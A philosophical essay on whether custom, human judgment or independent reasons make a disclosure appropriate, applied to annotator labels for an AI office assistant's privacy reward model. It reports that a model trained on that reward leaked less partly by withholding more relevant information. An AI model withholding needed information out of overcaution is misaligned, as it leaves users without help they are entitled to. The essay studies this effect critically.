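Hindriks could reply that accepting a rule does not require approving of it. People can accept a banknote as money while thinking the currency badly run, and the office workers might accept that silence is the rule while wishing it were not. This reply works if the workers know one another's views. It is less convincing if each wrongly believes that the others care about the rule, a situation psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. The community's beliefs about itself are then false, so Hindriks's guarantee against error no longer applies.

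The dispute matters for annotation because, if Lawless is right, a developer could recruit annotators from the right community, receive honest answers about what each finds appropriate, and still get the norm wrong. The developer would then do better to ask what people in that community expect of one another.

A more serious objection applies to both acceptance theories and practice theories. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu quote Nissenbaum's warning that norms may reveal "the oppressive victories of some interests over others". Suppose everyone in an office accepts that managers may gossip about junior staff's illnesses, but that junior staff may not gossip about managers' illnesses. This acceptance shows what the norm is and may settle which disclosures fit it. We can still ask whether the gossip is appropriate, because acceptance cannot settle whether the custom is worth having.

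### What a suitable judge would conclude

Another possibility is that a disclosure is appropriate if and only if suitable people would judge it so under favourable conditions. This makes room for criticism of an office's customs without appealing to anything beyond human judgment, since even a unanimous office may be ill-informed or inattentive. Wright considered a theory of this kind for moral judgments and rejected it. His example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in detail, was the judgment "That remark of Jones's was culpably insensitive". The provisional equation is:

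If the conditions obtain, then (Jones's remark was culpably insensitive if and only if S judges that it was)

Wright then lists what a good judgment would require:

- S examines Jones's motives, the consequences of the remark, and the consequences that Jones could have foreseen.
- S makes no mistake of logic or of non-moral fact, and takes in every morally relevant consideration.
- S pays full attention and overlooks nothing.
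- S is morally suitable, which means having the right principles, intuitions or sentiments.
- S has no doubt that these conditions hold.

The requirement of moral suitability is the one that causes the trouble. To decide whether S has the right principles, we would need to know something about which remarks are culpably insensitive. But S's judgment was supposed to determine that, so the equation fails the independence condition. It also comes close to being trivial, because a judge whose principles are right, and who makes no other mistake, can hardly reach the wrong verdict. (The phrase "morally relevant" seems to raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Someone has to decide whether it matters that the listener had recently lost a parent.)

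Dropping the requirement would not help, because a clever, attentive and well-informed judge might have no sympathy for anyone, and we would not let that person's verdict determine whether Jones was at fault. Wright thinks the comparison with colour fails here. An optician can test a person's eyesight without presupposing the colour of the apple the person will later judge, but whether someone is fit to make moral judgments is "irreducibly, a moral question".

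Wright also rejects the comparison between insensitivity and shape, which judgments merely track. An object's shape is connected with its size, position and motion, and evolution can help to explain why people are good at perceiving it. He finds no similar connections for moral qualities, and no similar account of how people detect them. His argument rules out one way of showing that judgment makes moral facts, but it leaves open what does make them.

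### Whether social competence is enough

Disclosure may be an easier case, because it is partly a matter of etiquette. Knowing how to behave in an office seems to be a skill we could test without first deciding what good behaviour is. Nissenbaum notes that people who breach a norm often face surprise, anger or even punishment. A socially competent judge could therefore be someone who has worked in offices for years and whose own disclosures rarely provoke such reactions. Strimling and colleagues' data suggest another measure: how close a person's ratings are to the group's average in cases other than the disputed one. We could also require the judge to know all five parameters and have no personal stake.

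This description does not assume that reply B was inappropriate, so it seems to satisfy the independence condition. Social competence here replaces moral suitability, which was the obstacle in Wright's example.

But it matters which standard of appropriateness the judge is applying. If "appropriate" means "in line with custom here", competent judges will usually be right, but the obvious explanation is that they have learned a custom that existed before they were asked. By the second measure, for example, GPT-4.5 was more competent than every human participant in the study, but its predictions did not make any behaviour acceptable.

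If "appropriate" means "in line with norms worth having", a judge needs more than social competence. In the office where managers gossip about junior staff, a manager might have perfect manners by local standards, never offend anyone who matters to her, and see no harm in the gossip. Understanding the word "appropriate" would not be enough to know that her verdict was correct. The natural way to disqualify her is to say that her sense of other people's privacy is defective, which brings back the requirement that judges be morally suitable.

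Wright's argument therefore applies to disclosure except where neither custom nor the reasons for having a custom settle what is appropriate. Suppose Dana asked for confidentiality and then told half the office, and a colleague from the other half asks the assistant what is wrong. Considerate people who know all the facts might disagree about how the assistant should reply, perhaps without either side having missed anything. If people's judgments ever make a disclosure appropriate or inappropriate, they probably do so in cases like this.

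The *PrivacyAlign* dataset (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) shows how easy it is to switch between the two roles of judgment. The researchers collected judgments from 599 annotators on pairs of replies by AI agents, and they write that human judgment "does not merely label privacy violations but also helps define them". They then made gold labels for 30 of the test items themselves. On whether a reply leaked sensitive information, the annotators' majority agreed with these labels at 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the annotators' judgments defined a leak, each disagreement would be an error by the researchers. But the researchers use their own labels as the benchmark, and they tell the AI judge that scores new replies to treat the annotations as guidance, not ground truth.

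This can be made consistent by supposing that careful judgments define a leak and that paid annotators' judgments only approximate them. The researchers describe their labels as careful, and anyone can check whether a judgment was made carefully without assuming which replies leak. But the claim that human judgment helps define privacy violations would then be about better judgments than most of those in the dataset.

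### Legal standards based on people's responses

Courts have had to decide in detail whose responses count and what question those people are answering, for example in British law on what doctors must tell their patients. That law concerns information that should be shared, whereas Dana's case concerns information that shouldn't be.

The older approach, the Bolam test, protected a doctor who had followed a practice accepted by a responsible body of doctors. In *Sidaway* (1985), the House of Lords considered how far the test applied to warnings about risk. The commentary *R.I.P. Sidaway* calls the attempt by one of the judges, Lord Bridge, to limit the test "meagre and somewhat confusing", and suggests that doctors' lawyers had more reason than patients' lawyers to welcome the decision.

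The Supreme Court changed the standard in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery's son was born with cerebral palsy in 1999 after complications during delivery (Dorotheou, 2015, *Case Comment*). According to a Legal Action Group summary, the doctor had not told Montgomery about a 9–10% risk of a serious complication. The doctor's reason was that most women told of the risk chose a caesarean, which the doctor thought was not in their interests.

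Under the new standard, doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks. According to the case note *Change in Doctors’ Information Obligations*, a risk is material if it would probably matter to "a reasonable person in the patient’s position", or if the doctor knows or ought to know it would matter to this particular patient. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* adds that the significance of a risk cannot be reduced to percentages. PNBA's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* explains that courts, not medical experts, decide whether a risk is material.

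The older standard, the Bolam test, was a form of acceptance-dependence in which the group was the medical profession. The newer one depends on how patients would respond, whatever doctors accept. The doctor's reason for staying silent would have been a defence under the Bolam test if enough responsible doctors had reasoned the same way. Under the new test it is close to an admission of fault, because the doctor was in effect predicting that patients would find the risk significant.

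The materiality test also avoids the circularity in Wright's example, because the response it asks about is different from the verdict it supports. The court does not ask whether a reasonable patient would judge that the doctor had a duty to speak. It asks whether the patient would care about the risk, and we can find out what patients care about without first deciding what doctors owe them. (The word "reasonable" may bring some of the difficulty back, depending on whether a reasonable person is an average one or an ideal one.)

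The court based doctors' duty to disclose what patients care about on patients' right to decide what happens to their own bodies. The test does not show that doctors have this duty, and no survey of patients' responses could have established it. As a limited exception, a doctor may withhold information if disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health.

American law on publicity about private life uses a different response, offence, as part of its test. Under section 652D of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a person who publicises a matter from someone else's private life may be liable if the publicity "would be highly offensive to a reasonable person" and the matter is not of legitimate concern to the public. The commentary ties the protection to the customs of the time and place, so the same revelation might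 lead to liability in one town but not in another.

Reply B would almost certainly fall outside this rule, since telling one colleague is not publicity. The rule also covers only "highly" offensive disclosures and leaves ordinary indiscretions to custom. Offence is necessary for liability but not sufficient, because the public may have a legitimate interest in a fact that any reasonable person would hate to see published, such as a head of government's concealed illness.

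A similar rule for Dana's case might be that a disclosure is inappropriate if a reasonable person in Dana's position would mind it. This rule satisfies the independence condition and may be a good guide to most office cases. But it is false as a general definition, because a doctor's report of a patient's infectious disease can be appropriate even though the patient may well mind it.

### Harms and rights that nobody's judgment creates

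These exceptions suggest that something other than human judgment determines whether a disclosure is appropriate. Perhaps revealing Dana's surgery was wrong because it could damage Dana's career or violated a right to confidentiality. If so, it would have been wrong even if everyone had approved.

*Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?* (Sun 2026) defends the coherence of this kind of view, although Sun thinks that reasons for action do depend on people's responses. In Sun's example, an observer sees someone torturing a baby and comes to believe that it is wrong. If being wrong is the same property as causing unnecessary harm, then the wrongness does not depend on what any observer thinks, and it helps to explain the belief, because the observer recognised the harm. The observer also needed a psychology that responds to harm, but that does not make the wrongness depend on the observer's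 psychology, just as needing eyes to see a tree does not make the tree depend on eyesight.

The main strength of this position is that it explains how a whole office can be wrong. If gossip about junior staff harms them unfairly, it is wrong even if everyone in the office accepts it. Sun adds that people seem to want moral concepts so that they can say something matters regardless of what anyone cares about. If a theory makes moral reasons depend on our attitudes, it is not obvious why we should keep using those concepts.

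But harms and rights leave many questions about disclosure unanswered. Asking a coworker about pay is rude in one office and routine in another, and it would be strange to insist that one of them must be mistaken. The harm also depends on custom. News of the surgery embarrasses Dana partly because people in that office treat operations as private. The same news might do no harm among the colleagues who discuss operations casually.

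A defender could say that the relevant right is more general, such as a right that people keep the confidences they accept, but convention largely determines what counts as accepting a confidence. In some settings a nod is enough, and in others everyone understands that they should not repeat what they hear in a certain room. Similarly, drivers have a duty not to endanger one another that does not depend on anyone's opinion, but this duty does not determine which side of the road to use until a community has settled on one.

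### Custom, judgment and independent reasons together

The fourth position combines the other three. Custom sets the default, judgment decides the cases that custom leaves open, and reasons independent of both can count against both. Nissenbaum's theory includes the first and third parts, as a presumption in favour of established norms and a method for criticising them. Nissenbaum does not claim that anyone's judgment makes a disclosure appropriate, so the second part needs a model from elsewhere.

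On Hindriks's account, a US law is constitutional if and only if it does not conflict with the constitution and the Supreme Court has not declared it unconstitutional under normal conditions, which include proper care, full information and no bribes. The constitution's content decides the matter where it is clear, but where it is unclear, the court's actual ruling determines which answer is correct. The court has limited freedom in choosing that answer. Similarly, Hindriks argues that even in games where the referee's call creates the goal, no goal is scored if the referee calls one while the ball is in midfield.

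In Dana's case, the request for confidentiality probably makes the answer clear. An office that honours such requests has an easily justified custom that covers this one. The sixteen informed annotators who preferred reply B were then wrong about what was appropriate, if that was what they were judging. They may instead have preferred it for being more helpful. If Dana has already told half the office, there may be no custom that applies, and a considered judgment might settle what is appropriate, as a ruling would.

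The driving example suggests that independent reasons can overrule custom and judgment without deciding everything. The duty not to endanger others rules out driving on whichever side one likes, but it leaves two acceptable arrangements, and only custom or a decision makes one of them correct. Independent reasons may similarly rule out the managers' gossip while leaving several acceptable ways to handle news that is already half public. That would answer the objection that this position is no different from the previous one because reasons that can overrule custom and judgment also determine how much weight they have.

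It is harder to say where the range of acceptable answers ends. Nissenbaum relies on the purposes of a context, but admits that people argue about them. For example, they disagree about whether healthcare should put prevention before cure, and whether doctors should follow their patients' choices or steer them. If only judgment can settle what healthcare is for, the reasons that were supposed to be independent of judgment depend on it.

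Weak evidence suggests that people already think in layers. In several studies that Sun cites, participants judged whether two people who disagreed about a moral question could both be right. They were more likely to say that at least one must be mistaken when the act was seriously wrong, like racial discrimination or robbing a bank. This is roughly what one would expect if people believed that custom or opinion could settle minor matters but not grave ones. Sun prefers a different explanation, that participants who say both can be right may only mean that the act is permissible in some situations and not in others, which is compatible with any theory of what makes it permissible.

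Despite these difficulties, the layered position seems to me the most defensible— 

it is the only one of the four that allows customs to differ without error and still lets a whole office be wrong. The legal standards have a similar structure. The American rule refers to local custom, a reasonable person's response and the legitimate concerns of the public, and the court in *Montgomery* appealed to patients' autonomy to overturn a professional custom.

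However, if judgment settles hard cases as a court does, annotators may not be the right people to settle them. According to Hindriks, a ruling has its effect only because enough people accept the authority of whoever makes it. Players accept the referee's authority, but nobody in Dana's office has agreed to be bound by a developer's annotators. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggest that groups such as researchers, government representatives and industry professionals might need to deliberate to agree on privacy norms. Such a body might have more authority than annotators, although Dana's colleagues could still ask why they had no part in it.

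The annotators' votes are at most evidence of what the office would decide for itself, unless the annotators have that authority. If they do, a vote of 54 to 16 could be evidence about a custom when Dana's request is clear, but could help make the answer correct when Dana has told half the office. The training data would contain the same seventy labels in both cases.

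## Actual judges and idealized judges

Suppose people's judgments do settle what the assistant may tell a colleague once Dana has told half the office. Some of the seventy annotators who had read Dana's request may have been tired or fond of gossip, and perhaps none had ever had an operation and heard colleagues discussing it. The standard could be the judgments they actually made, or the ones they would make if they were better informed, more attentive or otherwise improved. Philosophers call replacing actual responses with improved ones idealization.

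### From the ordinary observer to the ideal one

In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth made the most demanding proposal, analysing moral claims as claims about how an "ideal observer" would react. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine them all vividly. The observer also has no personal interest in the case, stays calm, judges consistently and is otherwise a normal human being.

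Each trait excludes a kind of bad judge. The knowledge requirement excludes the thirty annotators who had missed Dana's request, and the imagination requirement excludes anyone who read it without picturing how Dana would feel. The requirement to be disinterested excludes the curious colleague, who has an interest in the answer, and the requirement to be calm excludes someone who has just quarrelled with Dana. Firth's observer has to know all the non-moral facts, so nobody has to decide beforehand which of them are morally relevant. Having to decide this was a difficulty for Wright's conditions for judging Jones's remark.

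In *Dispositional theories of value*, David Lewis (1999) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, the important condition is full imaginative acquaintance, which means imagining accurately and completely what the thing would be like. Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that Lewis does not also require the judge to have all true information. An annotator could know nothing about the company's privacy policy and still qualify, as long as she could imagine the disclosure and its effects. Lewis's condition excludes people who approve of something only because they have not thought about what it would be like, but it does not require judges to be impartial. Lewis also lists "Who are 'we'?" among the questions his definition raises, so improving the judges does not settle which people to improve.

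Pettit distinguishes normal conditions, in which nothing distorts the judgment, from ideal conditions, in which the judge also has unlimited information and ability. Replacing a yellow street lamp with daylight makes the conditions for judging colour normal. Giving the observer eyes that can separate shades no human can tell apart brings the conditions closer to ideal. Similarly, a rested annotator who has read Dana's request may be judging under normal conditions, but an ideal annotator would also know what every colleague would do with the news.

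Wright relies on statistically normal conditions to avoid requiring "whatever it takes" to be right. But a purely statistical standard counts common faults as normal. If most annotators hurry, the standard cannot exclude hurrying. Wright's list of conditions for judging colour requires the observer to pay attention, even if inattention is common.

A less idealized judge is also easier to consult. A developer can recruit rested people and show them the request, but cannot consult Firth's observer, which is hypothetical.

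### Enoch's watch

David Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, argues that theories on which responses make the facts have no good reason to idealize. The argument starts from a case in which improving a source of information clearly does make sense:

1. Before relying on a watch to learn the time, it makes sense to charge the battery or clean the mechanism.
2. It makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch, and a watch in good order is more likely to show the time correctly.
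3. If the watch's reading made it a certain time, any reading would be correct, and nobody would have this reason to improve the watch.
4. On a theory in which people's responses make the facts, those responses are like the reading of this imaginary watch.
5. Such a theory therefore lacks the natural reason for improving the people whose responses count.
6. No other reason is both good and compatible with the theory.
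7. The theory therefore has no justification for idealizing.

A theorist could accept the conclusion and let actual responses count, but that leads to implausible verdicts. Sobel gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they would be miserable together. If her actual desire determined what was good for her, the marriage would be good for her. Enoch's opponents therefore face a dilemma, since they can justify a version of their theory that gives the wrong answers but seem to have no justification for idealizing responses to get better ones.

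Step 6 is the most open to doubt. Enoch supports it by considering the other reasons that defenders of idealization might give.

One argument for idealization is that it gives the right verdicts. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument but replies that a great many theories could give the same verdicts. A theory needs other support as well, because the theorist may simply have adjusted the conditions until the verdicts came out right.

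Lewis suggested a better reason for idealization: it matches how people ordinarily justify their views about value. When people are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully, and they then trust their desires more. Enoch replies that people do this because they implicitly believe that some things are valuable independently of anyone's responses, and that careful imagination helps to detect which. That belief may be false, but it would explain why people trust their desires more after careful imagination, much as they trust a watch more after cleaning it.

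Enoch concedes that his argument does not damage revisionary theories. A revisionary theorist agrees that ordinary thought presupposes independent values but holds that there are none. The theorist proposes to keep the practice of careful imagining and let "value" mean whatever people would favour as a result. The concession is large because, as Sobel observes, many prominent defenders of idealization, including Lewis, offered their theories as revisionary ones.

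Sun doubts that revision is justified for morality. Revision might change the subject rather than improve how we think about it, and someone who decides that moral talk rests on a mistake could give it up instead of revising it. That worry seems less serious for office manners, because people would still need a shared understanding of what they may repeat about one another, even if they stopped believing that it reflected anything independent of them.

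### Sobel's taste test

Sobel's reply is that information has a role Enoch overlooked. It shows people what an option would really be like.

In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the organisers might have the taster cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste does not always spoil the same flavour. These steps don't assume that any particular flavour is the right answer, and the organisers could even run the test without knowing which flavour was which. The steps are meant to give the taster accurate information about what each flavour is like to eat, so her preference can still determine which one is her favourite.

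Sobel thinks the same reasoning supports idealizing desires in general. If a person wants something only because she is wrong about what it is like, her desire is in a sense not for the thing as it is. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants the happy marriage she imagines, which she cannot have. If a theory bases a person's good on what she wants, that is itself a reason to favor informed desires, because they are more truly desires for their objects.

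This also answers the suspicion that philosophers chose the ideal conditions to get the verdicts they wanted. Sobel points out that full information would have been a strange choice for that purpose, because it is hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

Enoch had also argued that the concerns behind these theories favour actual responses. For example, the philosopher Peter Railton held that what is good for a person must suit that person, and Enoch takes this to mean the person as she actually is. Sobel replies that an ice cream can suit someone who has never tried it. Visitors to a town ask locals with similar tastes where to eat, and it would be odd for them to refuse the advice because it might give them new desires. People may also feel alienated from desires they already have, so counting every actual desire would not guarantee the connection Railton wanted.

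Sobel's justification is only as good as the information the ideal conditions can provide. In earlier work, Sobel doubted that one person could know what all the possible first kisses in her life would be like. Experiencing one would change her, so she could not experience the next as someone who had never kissed anyone. Firth's observer has a similar problem on a larger scale, since a person who knows every fact may no longer be able to imagine accurately being surprised by one.

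Enoch defended the original challenge in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a reply to Sobel that again starts from the fact that these theorists rarely let all our actual responses count. A critic can still ask why a desire should have authority over a person's good because it is accurate about its object. Sobel's best answer is that the theory always gave authority to wanting the thing itself, and accuracy makes the desire a desire for that thing. That is convincing for ice cream, where the authority has little else to depend on.

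### Colour needs conditions too

Marko Jurjako argues in *Normative reasons* that a response-dependent theory can answer Enoch if it can distinguish appearance from reality, and he uses colour as the model. Anyone who thinks colours depend on how things look must specify the lighting and the observer, or a white wall would turn red whenever it looked red under a red lamp. These conditions are needed because colour judgments can be mistaken, whether or not colours are independent of us.

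The analogy seems to refute the claim that a theory of this kind has no reason to set any conditions. But it supports much less than Firth wanted. We need only normal daylight and normal eyesight to distinguish looking red from being red, and superhuman vision would add nothing to the distinction. Showing that a theory needs some conditions also doesn't settle which ones it should use. A theory that counted only how things look under red lamps would still allow for mistakes, because things could look different in daylight. Pettit's account of how speakers discount distorting influences could explain the choice, but it assumes that speakers are trying to pick out a property that surfaces have anyway. Enoch could accept this explanation, because we clean a watch for the same reason, to track something that doesn't depend on the watch.

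The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked how different its roles can be. These differences matter here because "idealization" can refer to switching off a red lamp, telling an annotator about Dana's request, or making the annotator kinder, and a reason for one of these changes may not be a reason for the others.

### Whether the reply extends to other people's disclosures

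Sobel discusses what is good for a person, although a footnote suggests that the argument also extends to reasons for action. Enoch's challenge was supposed to defeat idealization everywhere, so Sobel needs only one counterexample. Sobel admits that response-dependent theories become more controversial as they move away from matters of taste. An annotator's judgment of reply B is not purely a matter of taste, since the information is about Dana.

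Part of the reply carries over easily to the annotators. The thirty who had not seen the request were in effect judging a different disclosure, just as the woman wanted a marriage she could not have. Sobel's argument therefore justifies discounting their choices even if human judgment determines which answer is correct.

The reply gives no reason to require impartiality. An annotator might know exactly how embarrassed Dana will be and find the prospect entertaining. She approves of the disclosure as it really is, so Sobel's argument gives no grounds for excluding her. This problem cannot arise in the ice-cream test, because the person who tastes is also the person whose favourite is in question. In Dana's case, the judge enjoys the gossip while Dana suffers the embarrassment. We could require the judge to care about Dana, but how much she should care is a moral question, so Wright's objection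 to morally suitable judges would apply again.

Wanting something is also different from judging it appropriate. In *Dispositional Theories of Value*, a 1989 symposium by Smith, Lewis and Johnston, Michael Smith discusses Philippa Foot's example of a rule of etiquette that a letter written in the third person should be answered in the third person. Someone can recognise this rule without wanting to follow it. Likewise, an annotator may know that colleagues should not mention Dana's surgery and still want to hear all about it. Giving her more information might strengthen her curiosity without changing her view of the rule. If the standard depends on what people judge to be appropriate, idealizing their desires could improve those desires without improving the judgments that set the standard.

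Another reason to require impartiality is fairness. An assembly, for example, may bar members from voting on a motion they would profit from. The rule is meant to make the procedure fair to the people who must live with the result. It doesn't help the vote detect whether the motion has passed, since the vote itself decides that. A rule excluding the curious colleague from judging Dana's case could have the same purpose.

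Enoch might object that this reason relies on fairness, a value that the votes did not create. This is a serious objection to the view that responses create all values. It is not a problem for the more limited view that judgment settles only the cases left open by custom and independent reasons, because fairness can be one of those reasons.

But fairness supports filtering actual annotators much more than it supports replacing them with an imaginary judge such as Firth's observer. The losing side in a vote may accept that a member with a stake in the outcome should have abstained, but it would not accept that the motion failed because the members would have rejected it if they had known everything. There is also no guarantee that all ideal judges would agree.

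### What people mean by "reasonable"

The legal tests for disclosure refer to a reasonable person but do not specify whether this person is average or ideal. Experiments suggest that ordinary speakers use "reasonable" to mean something in between.

In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (2018), Kevin Tobia adapted a method that Bear and Knobe had used to study the word "normal". In the first experiment, 48 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, estimated the reasonable quantity of twenty things, such as the number of books a person reads in a year. Tobia compared their mean answers with the average and ideal quantities that Bear and Knobe's participants had given. The reasonable quantity fell between the average and the ideal for 17 of the 20 items, compared with about a third expected by chance. In the second experiment, another 59 people answered the same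 questions while imagining that they were on a jury, and the reasonable quantity fell between the average and the ideal for 18 of the 20 items.

The third experiment used thirteen questions closer to real legal disputes, such as how long a criminal trial may be delayed. Tobia divided 217 people into four groups and asked each group to estimate either the average, ideal, reasonable or legally reasonable quantity. Both the reasonable and the legally reasonable estimates fell between the average and the ideal for 11 of the 13 questions. The evidence was weaker for the group that estimated the reasonable quantity without legal context. Estimates of the average did not significantly improve predictions of this group's answers by the strict threshold Tobia had set, and a model that used both the average and the ideal had only about twice the support of one that used the ideal alone.

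Reasonable quantities nearly always fell on the same side of the ideal as the average. Tobia points out that they should fall on either side about equally often if people who disagree about the ideal are simply splitting the difference between their ideals, uninfluenced by actual behaviour.

*The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the study in ten countries with 2,351 participants. Each person estimated either the average, the ideal or the legally reasonable quantity for 33 questions. The table gives some of the answers, with means from the 2018 study and medians from the later one.

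| Question | Average | Legally reasonable | Ideal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weeks before a criminal trial (2018) | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Loud events a year near a quiet neighbourhood, Italy | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| Loud events a year near a quiet neighbourhood, US | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Hours' notice before a landlord enters, Germany | 36 | 48 | 55 |
| Hours' notice before a landlord enters, US | 24 | 24 | 24 |

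In nine of the countries, the reasonable answer was between the average and the ideal, or equal to one of them, for 85% to 100% of the questions. The share was also 85% among a separate group of 53 Polish legal experts. Counting ties makes the pattern look stronger than it is, as the American answers about landlords show. Without ties, the share was above half in eight countries and 48.5% in Lithuania.

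India was the exception, with 30% including ties and none without them. The Indian participants also gave a higher figure for the ideal percentage of bullied schoolchildren than for the average one, so some of them probably misunderstood the questions. The researchers recruited people differently across countries, from online panels to word of mouth, and warn against reading the differences between countries as differences in attitude.

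These were ordinary, unidealized people, yet they did not treat common behaviour as automatically reasonable. So even if actual judges set the standard, what people commonly do can fall short of it. Most people in an office might repeat medical news and still judge, when asked, that a reasonable colleague would repeat less of it. Ordinary judgment already has some of the independence from custom that idealization was supposed to provide.

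Custom still has a strong influence. In an earlier experiment that Tobia and colleagues review, 99 Americans read about accidents and judged whether the defendant had been negligent. Their answers depended on whether 10% or 90% of people in the defendant's position would have taken a precaution, but not on whether the precaution was worth its cost. When the same researcher gave the materials to a small class of law and economics students, almost all of them applied a purely economic standard. Both groups may have been attentive and well informed. If so, such conditions do not determine which standard a judge applies.

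In a survey of more than 600 American law professors, 84% thought that what is ordinary or customary should generally inform legal assessments of reasonableness. 70% thought the same about what is good, such as what is just or fair, and 40% about what is efficient. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, concludes from the research so far that the ordinary notion of reasonableness is neither intuitive cost-benefit analysis nor a demanding moral criterion.

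People also seem to imagine a reasonable person by starting from someone real. *How to make a reasonable person* reports experiments in which participants constructed the reasonable person from the actual defendant, keeping the attributes they considered normal. This approach is closer to Pettit's normal conditions than to Firth's observer, because it corrects only what went wrong and keeps the rest of the person the same.

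None of these studies tested whether a reply like B is appropriate. They mostly asked for quantities, which can fall between an average and an ideal, whereas the assistant either mentions the surgery or does not. Tobia and colleagues note that their results do not show how far conduct must depart from the reasonable amount before people call it unreasonable.

More information does not always make these judgments better. *Reasonableness on the Clapham Omnibus* (Kneer, 2022) reports three studies suggesting that people's judgments of reasonableness depend on how things turned out. In an older experiment that Tobia and colleagues describe, mock jurors assessed therapists who had judged how dangerous a patient was. Of those told that the patient later became violent, 24% found the therapist negligent, compared with 6% of those told there was no violence and 9% of those told nothing about the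 outcome.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a bias or a sensible way to judge. If it is a bias, an annotator who learns that Dana's colleagues were kind about the surgery may be a worse judge of reply B than one who does not. Firth's observer would know every outcome but is otherwise a normal human being, and normal human beings seem to be swayed by outcomes.

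## What counts as an error in a reward model

Developers rely on actual annotators, and whether an annotator's label is wrong depends on what the annotator was supposed to contribute. Coyne describes three possible roles, called extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. A label is therefore wrong if the designers would have chosen differently, and they have no reason to keep it. Suppose the company behind the office assistant has decided that the assistant should never mention anyone's health. An annotator who prefers reply B is then wrong, even if everybody in Dana's office would agree with her.

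Annotators may instead provide evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is toxic, or about what a community thinks. A label about toxicity is wrong if it does not match the fact. Coyne points out that an annotator can provide evidence of a community's views by being good at detecting what others think or just by belonging to a representative pool. An annotator who chooses reply B because she expects the office to approve of it is wrong if the office would not. But if her job is to represent people like herself, an honest preference for B is not a mistake even if few people share it, because the designers want to know how many do.

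Under the authority view, annotators act as a "mini-legislature", and designers have reason to follow the annotators' choices because of who the annotators are. There is no separate correct answer against which to check such a label, but the label can still break the rules for making one. Coyne requires a ruling on harmfulness to express a reasonable view of harmfulness and not of something else. An annotator who voted for reply B because it was funnier would have broken this rule.

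Annotators often can't tell which role they have. "Which best fits company policy?" suggests extension, and "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" suggests evidence. But OpenAI told annotators for an early model to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne notes that an annotator could take this to mean the company's standard, the community's or her own, and thinks such instructions may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. Even two annotators who both choose A may be answering different questions.

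### Which roles can be combined

Coyne considers combining authority and extension flatly inconsistent. If designers select annotators for agreeing with them and overrule those who stop agreeing, the annotators lack the independence that authority requires. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because the designers' views and the facts are different targets. The exception is when the designers themselves want to follow some other standard. For example, if they want the assistant to respect whatever Dana's office thinks, an annotator who accurately reports the office's view gives them what they want, even if the designers privately disagree with that view.

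Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, who argues that people have reason to comply with a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random. On this view, a label can be binding even when it is wrong.

A company may also misdescribe its annotators' role by presenting them as representatives of the public but removing those who disagree with its staff. It may then seem to share responsibility for the assistant's behaviour while keeping control of it. Coyne compares this to laundering. The practice also obscures what counts as an error, since the public would judge the labels by its own views and the company would judge them by its staff's.

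### Judges who make a norm without ruling on it

A community's beliefs or values constitute some standards, such as what counts as offensive. Coyne treats people's judgments as evidence of these standards. This may seem odd, because if people's judgments make the norm, it is not obvious how those same people's judgments could be only evidence of it.

An opinion poll before an election works the same way. A voter's answer to the pollster is evidence of how she and others will vote, but only her vote helps decide the election. Annotators may likewise belong to the group whose judgments settle which disclosures are appropriate, but they can't settle the matter by filling in a form. If all hundred annotators chose reply B as a joke, reply B would be no more appropriate than before.

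This kind of evidence differs from a thermometer reading. A poll could not be wrong about an election result if it reached every voter and they all answered honestly and then voted as they said they would. So if a norm is judgment-constituted, annotators could in principle match the right group and the right judging conditions so closely that they could not be wrong about it. If their judgments only track the norm, they could be wrong no matter who is sampled.

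### Five ways to be wrong

A reward model trained on such labels can go wrong in at least five ways. Some of these count as errors only under certain views of what makes a disclosure appropriate.

| Error | If a community's acceptance makes the norm | If suitable judges make it | If harms and rights make it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mispredicting the labels | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Predicting labels given under poor conditions | Possible, if annotators misreport their customs | Possible | Possible |
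| Predicting the wrong people's judgments | Possible | Possible, if the people asked are unsuitable | Possible only if others would judge more accurately |
| Giving a firm score where nobody has judged or judges would split | Possible | Possible, if suitable judges would split | Not an error in itself, since there may be an answer anyway |
| Sharing a mistake with every judge | Possible only if members misread one another | Impossible, if all are suitable and well placed | Possible |

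On the layered position, where custom, judgment and independent reasons each settle some cases, the relevant column varies from case to case.

When most annotators prefer reply A, a reward model that scores reply B higher mispredicts their labels. Comparing its scores with new labels from similar annotators is enough to reveal this error. The model has failed at what it was trained to do, although it might still be right by luck about which reply is better. For example, if most annotators had missed Dana's request and preferred B, a reward model that wrongly predicted a majority for A would have been closer to the truth.

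Tamber and colleagues tested for this kind of error in the *PrivacyAlign* project. They trained three reward models to predict which of two replies annotators preferred and whether each reply leaked sensitive information. On 200 held-out pairs, with a tie as a third possible answer, the models predicted the preference correctly 77% to 83% of the time, up from 43% to 52% before training.

But the held-out replies resembled the training data, and a language model can learn to write replies that do not. The researchers had not trained the reward models to predict whether a reply omitted something the task required, because annotators had marked too few omissions. When they used the most accurate reward model to train a small language model, the share of its replies that leaked fell from 56% to 28%, while the share that omitted something relevant rose from 53% to 62%. The share with neither fault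 still rose, from 19% to 26%, but the language model had apparently learned to avoid leaks partly by withholding more. The equivalent in Dana's office would be an assistant refusing to say who is covering for her. Annotators might well reject that reply, but an accuracy test that contains no such replies cannot reveal the problem.

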